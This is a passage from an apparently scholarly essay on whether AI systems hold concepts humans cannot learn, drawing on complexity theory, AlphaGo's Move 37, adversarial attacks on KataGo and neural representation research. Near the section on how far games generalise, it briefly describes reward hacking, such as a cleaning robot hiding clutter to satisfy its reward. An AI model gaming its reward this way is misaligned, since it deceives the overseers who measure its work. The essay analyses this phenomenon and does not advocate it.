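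The unit distance proof is a real example of this. OpenAI's model must have performed an enormous number of operations to find it, but the mathematicians who condensed it to a few pages didn't have to repeat those operations.

A reader commenting on Blackford's announcement of the interview objects that we can grasp complex relationships only if we hold enough of them in mind at once, so simple minds are at a disadvantage even when they can carry out every step. A notebook doesn't remove that limit, but compression can ease it, because a new concept lets us treat many details as a single item.

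However, some truths have no short explanation. Suppose we toss a coin n times and record the results as a string of ones and zeros. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of that length and only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so any method that shortened them all would give two of them the same short version. No method can shorten even one string in a thousand by more than ten digits. The record of a million tosses therefore almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. This doesn't undermine the confinement claim, because the record contains nothing to understand. A machine has to store it digit by digit, and a person can read it the same way.

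Mathematics has more troubling cases, because some short statements have only extremely long proofs. This follows from a result of the 1930s, when Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it is provable in a given consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most 2<sup>n</sup> symbols. A machine could then determine whether a statement was provable by checking every string up to that length, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. The same reasoning rules out any other limit we could calculate from n. New axioms may shorten some of these proofs, but the enlarged system will have extremely long proofs of its own.

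A neural network might rely on a real regularity whose shortest accurate statement fills a million pages. No teacher could shorten the statement, so, like the 10,000-page proof, it would be out of reach in practice. The theory of computation doesn't establish whether a person with time to read every page would understand the regularity or would only have checked it.

### When differences in amount become differences in kind

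Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some obstacles that put a computation out of reach only in practice deserve as much attention from philosophers as absolute limits. Whether a computation takes 10 seconds or 20 is a matter for engineers, but the gap between 10 seconds and 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup> seconds is so vast that we have to treat it as a difference in kind. Aaronson compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length, and writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it. At one digit a second, writing the number takes about 17 minutes, while no physical process could ever finish the counting.

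Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Theorists treat this kind of growth, called polynomial, as efficient. Trying every string of n ones and zeros takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so each extra digit doubles the work. They treat this kind, called exponential, as inefficient. Aaronson admits that the distinction is rough, because a method that took 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps would be much faster in practice than one that took n<sup>10000</sup>.

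Kurt Gödel saw the importance of this in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A computer can always find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every candidate. But as Aaronson notes, if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check all 2<sup>1000</sup> of them. Gödel asked whether a much faster method exists, which is essentially what computer scientists now call the P versus NP problem. Most of them assume the answer is no. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and people could follow a machine's solution to such a problem even if they could never have found it themselves.

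Aaronson is right that resources matter this much, but his argument doesn't show an exponential gap between humans and machines. A person who simulates a computer by hand is slower by a fixed factor. If the computer does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the person does one, the person takes 10<sup>15</sup> times as long, whatever the size of the problem. A search whose steps grow exponentially with the size of the problem soon becomes impractical for both.

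The gap would grow with the size of the problem only if the machine had a better method, such as a polynomial-time method for a problem that people can solve only by brute force. People could close that part of the gap by learning the method. The fixed factor would remain, and it is easily large enough to matter within a human lifetime.

### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensible AI

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, "even in principle". His two claims are that nobody can explain certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible (*unexplainability*), and that no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of certain decisions (*incomprehensibility*).

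He imagines a neural network that decides whether to approve a mortgage by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and its weight is accurate but not very useful. Mentioning only the two most important facts makes the explanation easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision. He supports the general claim with the counting argument about strings, since an AI's decisions can be encoded as strings and some strings cannot be shortened without losing information.

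The counting argument shows that incompressible strings exist, but not that an AI's useful decisions are among them. Complete accuracy is also a very demanding standard. We can explain why a tyre's pressure rises on a hot day without describing every air molecule. Yampolskiy himself asks for an explanation that keeps all the information relevant to the decision, which may be much less than everything the network computed.

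Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility relies partly on the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks types of abstract machine by the patterns they can recognise. Finite automata, at the bottom, have a fixed amount of memory. A finite automaton cannot check, for strings of any length, whether a run of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. If it has 50 internal states and reads up to 50 opening brackets, there are 51 possible counts, from 0 to 50, so at least two counts must leave it in the same state, and it cannot tell them apart after that. A machine that also has a stack of symbols can do this task. Turing machines, at the top, have unlimited memory. Yampolskiy suggests that humans will fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, just as a finite automaton fails to recognise some patterns that a Turing machine can.

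But the hierarchy doesn't put people below AI. A person can keep count of brackets until the paper runs out, just as a computer can until its memory runs out. Both are finite automata if we count only the memory they actually have, and both can do what a Turing machine does if they can add memory whenever they need it. Yampolskiy grants that no superintelligent machine would really have infinite memory or speed, and that humans would belong to the same class if they had infinite time. He says that people will fail "in practice", so this part of his argument supports a weaker conclusion than he announces.

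He also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given system of axioms. He argues that if we match decisions with conjectures and explanations with proofs, some decisions must have no explanation. But he admits that the matching may not preserve what the decisions mean. We can also still account for how a program reached a decision, because anyone can verify a finite run step by step. There may be no proof within a given system that the decision was correct, but then the AI has no proof of it in that system either.

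In his remaining argument, Yampolskiy predicts that humans cannot understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever tested that high. But IQ scores compare people with one another, and no test measures what score a concept requires. His comparison with explaining reproduction to a small child is more persuasive, because adults often do replace the real explanation with a simpler one. This child, though, like the children in McGinn's example, will be able to understand the real explanation later.

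### A limit that runs the other way

The theory of computation also sets limits for machines, and one recent result describes tasks that humans can solve and certain AI systems cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system can have at most two of these properties:

- *Accuracy:* the system never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
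- *Trust:* everyone in some group of people assumes that the system is accurate. The assumption can be mistaken.
- *Human-level reasoning:* whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their simplest proof concerns a system, A, meant to determine whether a program always stops or can run forever. They write a program, G, that runs A on G itself. If A's answer is that G always stops, G goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, G stops immediately.

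Suppose A is accurate. It cannot answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. So A must give some other answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, even though A can never correctly give that answer. An improved system that handles G has the same limitation, because the same method produces a new program that the improved system cannot handle.

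In another version of the result, for any limit of T steps, there is a program that doesn't finish within the limit. People who trust the system can prove this in a few lines, but an accurate system has to run for nearly T steps before it can output the same conclusion.

The result resembles John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that people can see the truth of mathematical statements that no machine could prove. Critics replied that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan make a more limited claim, which depends on people trusting the system. They point out that their result concerns the worst case, so an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

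The theorem doesn't show that A lacks any concept that humans have. A can represent the question about G, but its answer would change what G does. The people who solve the problem have an advantage because G doesn't consult them. A person would face a similar problem with the sentence "Alice will never correctly assert this sentence". If Alice asserted it correctly, it would be true, so she wouldn't have asserted it correctly. This contradiction means that she never correctly asserts it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Alice can correctly say so. A second AI that trusted A and that G didn't consult could likewise prove that G stops.

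## What do machine moves beyond human play show?

Whether people can follow a more capable machine is easier to study where such machines already exist, and board games provide the longest record. The most famous example is a single move in Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

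In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won four of them and made its famous move in the second game.

### Move 37

AlphaGo was playing Black. Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge to claim territory on that side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, expected AlphaGo to support its stones in the lower right. Instead, AlphaGo played on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one step closer to the centre.

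Players call this a shoulder hit. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI researchers, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that Go players learn from a very young age to use a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. The rule exists because pressing on a stone from above invites the opponent to build solid territory underneath, and the higher the line, the more territory that is. A blog post written during the match, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, records its author's first impression that this was a beginner's move, since it let White firm up the whole right side. In return, Black gained influence (the effect that stones have on the area around them) towards the centre and the top of the board.

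Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee left his chair and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the games to colleagues. One of them, Marc Lanctot, recalls that the move made Baker stop mid-commentary. They spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan could be.

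AlphaGo chose the move using two neural networks and a search. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind had first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, and its training drew on games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The search simulated many possible continuations. At each step it followed the move with the highest score, which was roughly

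average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations run from that position so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 5 and P is 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 simulations, an untried move has a bonus of only 0.05, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. After a million simulations the bonus is 0.5, which will often be enough for the search to try the move. The bonus halves after the first try, and from there whether the search keeps trying the move depends largely on the results.

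That seems to be what happened with Move 37. The day after the game, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had checked AlphaGo's files and found that the move's probability was about 1 in 10,000. It was on the edge of the search, and AlphaGo ranked it higher after analysing the variations. The policy network had learned from human games that people hardly ever play such a move, but the search led AlphaGo to choose it anyway.

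### Beyond human thought or beyond human habit?

Google described the 1 in 10,000 figure as the chance that a human would play the move. The figure came from a network trained to predict human moves, not from a count of human games, and such a network has little data on very rare moves.

Moves this improbable are also more common than they sound. Suppose that in a typical position there are 200 empty points where a human has a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The human will then play on one of those points in 2% of turns, or about twice in a game where they make 100 moves. Most of these moves will be blunders, so Move 37 was unusual because it was good as well as very improbable.

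People still disagree about how good Move 37 was. Silver says it made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. But Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and lost ground through a few slack moves. The main developer of KataGo, a stronger and later Go program, takes a similar view in the forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37*. He says modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes over those few moves, and both players had other moves that were about as good. Still, the move holds up well, since according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played exactly the same move after making one other exchange first.

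The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. KataGo was trained on an enormous number of games against itself, so its network can now identify the move immediately, whereas AlphaGo had to search for it. He adds that brute calculation would not be enough to find the move, because the possible continuations are fairly obvious and the difficulty is in judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves.

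Professionals soon found ways to talk about this kind of judgement. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) explain the program's style in terms every serious player knows. In one game, AlphaGo made an exchange that strengthened White's position but improved Black's prospects elsewhere. Players usually avoid such exchanges because the loss is certain and the gain is not. In another, AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which an old saying associates with "only defeat". The stones surrounded only four points but separated two of White's groups, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both sides.

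Some of the new moves were easy to copy. Players had long considered early corner invasions a mistake because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo invaded early but left out several of the textbook exchanges, so it took the corner and gave away much less influence. At least one professional had tried this in an official game by the time Baker and Fan wrote.

These explanations may leave out the most important part. The KataGo developer doubts that anyone can give a "real" verbal explanation of Move 37, because the move depends on an overall sense of which positions are better. Another participant in the discussion calls the existing explanations just-so stories. But human champions often can't put their reasons into words either, so if this shows that the thought behind Move 37 is closed to people, much of what champions think is closed to people too. The developer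 places Move 37 on a continuum with surprising moves by top professionals, which strong amateurs might never consider. He thinks players can acquire the relevant intuition by practicing against programs, mostly without putting it into words.

Move 37 therefore seems to have been a move that humans could think of but habitually didn't play. It was a familiar kind of move on an unfamiliar line, and Silver says that players now regard it as reasonable. It also shows that people can think a thought without being able to put it fully into words. A requirement to state every reason in words could have ruled out Move 37, even though a person can learn to play such moves.

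### Lee's answer in game 4

Lee lost the third game as well. In the fourth, playing White, he was losing in the commentators' view until move 78, when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo replied badly. Its estimated chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 but collapsed at move 87, and it then made a series of very poor moves. Lee won and, according to DW, said afterwards that the program responded badly to unexpected moves.

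Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37, and gave the same estimate for Move 78. A human did play Move 78, so an estimate that low doesn't show that a move is beyond human thought.

After the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant". *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that a day later, after reviewing the game carefully, he was convinced that the move "didn't actually work". Analysis by later programs supports his second judgment. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (AI Sensei, 2020) found that KataGo, in AlphaGo's place, would have kept a comfortable lead. The move won because AlphaGo's search handled the complications badly, possibly because it had spent too little time on the critical line. The same kind of search that found Move 37 can therefore also miss things.

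This weakness hasn't entirely gone away. The KataGo developer says modern Go programs are stronger at judgement than at exact calculation, the reverse of what many people would expect. They still calculate better than people on average, but professionals can occasionally out-calculate them in sharp fights. He says it is unheard of for a person to beat them through better judgement over a whole game.

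### Learning from people or from scratch

AlphaGo began by imitating people. To find out whether that held it back, we can compare it with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which never saw a human game. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) describes this system.

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random play. A single network estimated both the probability of each move and the likely winner. Before each move, the program searched ahead by running 1,600 simulations. DeepMind then trained the network to match the moves the search preferred and to predict who eventually won. The search usually improved on the network's first guess, so training on its results gave later searches a better starting point. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

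For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a large collection of expert human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it did not end up the better player. AlphaGo Zero started out weaker but overtook it within 24 hours and became far stronger.

AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee. That result is more famous, but it is weaker evidence about imitation because the two programs differed in other ways as well. The comparison between the two networks is better evidence, though still imperfect. The human collection had roughly 160,000 games, many of them played by strong amateurs rather than leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned from about thirty times as many games, which may explain some of its advantage.

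A longer run of 40 days produced the strongest version. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, DeepMind rated its programs like this:

| Program | Human games in its training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | 3,055 |

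AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program, used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. It was rated about 330 points lower than AlphaGo Zero and lost to it by 89 games to 11. So learning from people at the start doesn't keep a program at the human level if self-play follows. A program that only imitates people is much more limited. In the last row, AlphaGo Zero's network had to play its first choice without calculating ahead, and it lost more than 2,000 points, which shows how much the program's strength depended on calculation.

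These results don't directly test whether making an AI reason in a form that people can follow limits it. DeepMind compared learning from human moves with learning from self-play, and neither network had to explain its moves. A system could learn entirely from its own games and still give readable reasons for its moves, or copy human moves without being able to give any.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered human ideas on its way to superhuman play. Go players have developed standard corner sequences, called joseki, over many centuries. Silver recalls that during its 40 days of training, the program discovered all the joseki that people play, then replaced some of them with variations that nobody knew. Professionals studied these variations, which Silver says have become normal in top-level competition.

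AlphaGo Zero learned things in a less human order. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, and beginners learn it in their first lessons. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in its training, after it had learned much subtler things. A person can follow a ladder as a single idea, in which one player runs and the other blocks until they reach the edge, while a network must learn to track it across many separate positions. So machines and people can find different things difficult, even if both eventually learn them.

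### Perfect chess that nobody can explain

The strangest play by any machine may come from chess programs that don't learn. An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with only a few pieces left, along with the result of perfect play and how long it takes. A computer builds the table backwards from every position that is already checkmate. It first marks each position where the player to move can give checkmate as a win in one. If all of a player's legal moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, it marks the position as a loss. It repeats these steps until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

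The results can embarrass experts. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used such a table to defend with a king and rook against a king and queen, an ending that textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win within 50 moves. He failed, although the position could be won in 31 with perfect play. He then studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

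With more pieces, studying may not help. Researchers at Moscow State University completed tables for seven-piece endings in 2012, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves, most of which seem to make no progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé discussed a six-piece ending that takes more than 200 moves to win, and judged that a grandmaster would be no better at it than someone who had learned chess the day before.

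Superhuman, incomprehensible play is not enough to show that a machine has thoughts closed to people. Tablebases are the best example we have of such play, and we know exactly how they work. Each entry amounts to a fact such as "White wins in 243 moves by moving the rook here", which any chess player understands. The computer reached it by repeating two simple rules a vast number of times. Nobody understands why the whole sequence of moves works, and the machine contains no representation of that either. There may be a pattern in the moves that someone will eventually explain, or the list of moves may be like the record of coin tosses in the previous section, with no description much shorter than itself.

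A Go network can't look up its moves in a table of every position, because a full-size board has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, far too many for any computer to store. It has to rely on features that carry over to new positions. A puzzling move by a Go network is therefore better evidence of an unfamiliar concept than a puzzling move from a table. But Go programs also search, and we can't tell from a single move how much of it came from a concept and how much from calculation. We would have to look inside the network to find out.

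### A simple plan the machines missed

By 2022 nobody expected a human to beat the best Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but was not good at Go in general.

Its most successful plan was to let KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring, usually around a small group of the attacker's own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, often while also playing elsewhere on the board. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and then loses the whole ring at once.

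People can learn this plan. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play. The method also worked against other strong Go programs. An ordinary player watching one of these games would have seen that the ring was in danger many moves before the program's evaluation changed.

So a program can be far stronger than any human and still fail to represent something that an amateur sees easily. We don't know exactly what goes wrong inside the network, but one possible explanation is that it counts the empty points around a chain by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This works for a chain with two ends, but on a ring the information can keep going round, so the network might count the same points twice.

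A machine found the plan, though, using reinforcement learning to discover a weakness that years of professional play had not exposed. The researchers learned from the attacker's games how to exploit it, and they learned quickly because the idea was simple. A machine can therefore be the first to find something that people can easily understand.

Later work found the weakness difficult to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to train KataGo on examples of the attack, and the second was to train it repeatedly against new attackers. The third was to build a Go program on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbouring patches of the board and combines the results. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers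 beat all three, mostly with variations on the same encirclement. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, the convolutional network can't be the whole explanation.

Despite this failure, these programs are still superhuman in ordinary games, and KataGo beats everyone who plays normally against it. But "superhuman" describes its results against its usual opponents, and those results don't show that it understands everything about Go that a human player does, let alone more.

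### How far do games generalise?

*AI Finds A Way* has similar stories from games that depend more on other people. In 2017 a poker program called Libratus defeated top professionals, partly by making enormous bets. Noam Brown, who led the project, recalls that with $100 in the pot, a human might bet $25 to $150, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Experts had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, but many adopted them after seeing that they could work with the right hands at the right moments.

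Diplodocus, a program from Meta, played a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players command European powers and may not talk. When it played Germany, it built mainly fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says this worked because most people playing France didn't consider a naval Germany a threat. He understands the strategy and suspects that it would improve his average result, but he still won't play the full opening because he hates the risk of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

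These cases fit the evidence from Go. Each time, people had learned to avoid a strategy for sensible reasons, and the program found an exception. This pattern may not hold generally, partly because we hear mostly about the strategies that somebody managed to explain. Games also leave less room for ideas foreign to people. People designed them and have studied Go for more than 2,500 years. Any plan in Go also eventually appears as stones that both players can see. A machine working on proteins or smells might need concepts that no game could prepare us to understand.

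Games also make it unusually easy to go beyond human habits. The rules never change, a computer can play millions of games in a few days, and it is always clear who won. Dharna and colleagues therefore claim proof of superhuman performance only on "constrained problems". Mathematics with a formal proof checker comes close to these conditions, but the checker can't determine which definitions are worth making or which theorems matter.

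Most reasoning has no such referee, so developers have to reward something that only roughly matches what they want. A system that is good at finding unexpected strategies will also find unexpected ways to get the reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, for example, may hide things under the table. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization process produces both these exploits and the brilliant moves.

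This makes it harder to interpret a surprising step in an open-ended argument. Redmond thought Move 37 was a mistake, but he could watch the rest of the game, and stronger programs later rechecked the position. If an AI recommends a strange economic policy, the results may take decades to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether the policy caused them.

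## Do AI systems hold concepts that humans lack, and can people learn them?

Researchers who look inside networks for unfamiliar concepts disagree about what to expect. Some think any capable learner will end up with roughly the concepts people have, because it learns about the same world. Others think a machine with a different history and training will sort things in ways people never have.

### Why machines might end up with our concepts

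John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, makes the case for shared concepts in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts from the fact that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. A balloon may hold 10<sup>23</sup> molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of what it will do from its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth conjectures that short summaries like these are mostly the concepts people already use, and that many kinds of minds would learn to use them too.

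Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. Suppose someone rolls a biased die thousands of times and splits the results into two batches. A summary of the results is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know the summary, one batch tells us nothing more about the other.
- We can work out the summary from either batch alone.

The die's bias very nearly meets both conditions. Suppose another mind uses a different summary that it can also work out from either batch. That summary can contain only what both batches reveal. Once we know the bias, the batches share no other information, so the bias must determine the other mind's summary. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the two minds have the same concept under different names.

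This argument supports convergence, but it assumes that the two minds observe the same things and make the same predictions about them. It also doesn't show that a mind will use only natural summaries, so a network could have all of our concepts and some others as well.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) looked for convergence in actual networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who thought the things we perceive are like shadows of a more basic reality.

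The researchers tested this with about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using a vision network to process the pictures and a language model to process the captions. For each item, they found the ten others with the most similar activations in each network, then counted how many appeared in both lists. If a picture of a lighthouse is close to pictures of harbours, its caption should be close to captions about harbours.

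More capable language models matched the vision networks better. The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so even the best pair agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. That is still far better than chance, since two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (ten items are about 1% of a thousand). Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

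A later paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger networks can score higher without being more alike, for two reasons. Networks with more numbers in each layer get higher scores by chance on some measures. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks have many more chances of a lucky match.

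Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) by shuffling the items, so that a picture no longer went with its own caption, and checking how high the scores still were. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, but not for those that compare neighbours. The networks increasingly placed the same items close together, but the distances between items did not become much more similar. Two maps of a town could similarly both put the school next to the library but show different distances between buildings.

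Researchers still disagree about convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can by itself remove the trend, so they think convergence in the overall arrangement remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. Agreement about neighbours is the best-supported form of convergence.

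Even if the networks' representations matched completely, that wouldn't show that their concepts are human, because the networks could all have learned a pattern that no person has noticed. Many of these networks learned from pictures people chose to take and text people chose to write, which could make their representations similar whatever the world is like. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations.

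Chess offers a more direct comparison with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, so it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, using simple trained models called probes. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the result doesn't show that AlphaZero relies on all of these concepts. Still, the result is much better evidence for Wentworth's conjecture than the similarity of two networks that both learned from people.

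### Why some of their concepts might be foreign

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, represents what humans know and what machines know as two overlapping circles. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), of which she is the senior author, uses the same diagram, with H for the concepts, knowledge and abilities of humans and M for those of machines. The paper focuses on M−H, which contains what only machines have, and criticizes most research on explaining neural networks for trying to force everything into the overlap.

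This picture allows for a great deal of convergence. AlphaZero could have nearly every concept that grandmasters have and still have a few more.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever define alien content as content that humans do not or cannot express, and they think sophisticated AI systems very plausibly have some. Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or an internal state mean what it does. Our word "water" means what it does partly because generations of speakers have drunk water, washed in it and talked about it. A network's states have a very different origin, so they may get their content in a different way. If so, a network that labels a picture "cat" as we would might still be using a different category that happens to match ours on familiar pictures.

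The words "do not or cannot" mean that this definition includes content people could learn to express, which wouldn't count against the confinement claim. Schut and colleagues are looking for such content, since they hypothesise that M−H contains something and that people can learn it.

### Patterns that people look straight past

Image classifiers show how much useful information people can miss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships. They altered each training picture very slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person nearly every new label would look wrong.

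They trained a second network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained in the usual way and 10% for guessing. Because the new labels were random, about a tenth of the pictures of each kind of object, including cats, had the label "cat", so the visible shapes were almost no help. The second network must have learned to recognise cats mainly from the faint patterns that the alterations introduced, so ordinary pictures of cats must contain those patterns too.

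A harder version of the experiment rules out the possibility that the visible shapes were helping. Ilyas and colleagues gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so anything a person would notice pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right.

This shows that a pattern can be useful for prediction without meaning anything to us. It is weaker evidence that AI systems hold concepts humans lack, because the patterns may be specific to one collection of photographs, and a tiny change to a picture can remove them. People also respond to these patterns to some degree. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than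 chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

Eye doctors had examined photographs of the back of the eye for decades without knowing that they showed the patient's sex. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks scored 0.97 at telling men from women, which means that, given photographs of a randomly chosen man and woman, they would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

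Other researchers have found the same thing with different data, though sometimes with lower accuracy. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, for *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning* (2021). It was right 86.5% of the time on other photographs from the same study and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. It did much worse on eyes with disease in the fovea, the small central area we use for sharp vision, which suggests that the fovea contains some of the information that indicates sex.

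In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari, Özturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out whether people could learn to see the difference between male and female eyes. They trained a network to tell the two apart and made images highlighting the areas that affected its answers. From these images they made 14 guesses about how the eyes might differ. Nine held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again in a third set. On average, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

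The repeated checks matter because people can see many different patterns in a highlighted image. If none of the 14 guesses were true, we would still expect about 0.7 false positives in a single round at the usual 5% threshold.

Delavari and colleagues then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterwards they did much better, improving by 2.63 standard deviations. This figure is relative to how much scores vary between people, so it can be large even if accuracy is modest. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points, for example, accuracy would have risen by about 13 points, from 50% to 63%.

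The doctors learned a new way to recognize categories they already knew, male and female, and the five differences are easy to put into words. The network may also use other differences that nobody has identified, or combine many tiny ones in a way too complex to describe briefly. We couldn't tell which, if either, from a gap in accuracy between trained doctors and the best network, because the doctors had only a brief lesson and the network trained for much longer.

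### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

More ambitiously, Schut and colleagues tried to find new concepts without knowing in advance what they were about. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent a concept in AlphaZero as a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a direction in the space of the network's activations. A position contains more of the concept when its activations lie further along that direction.

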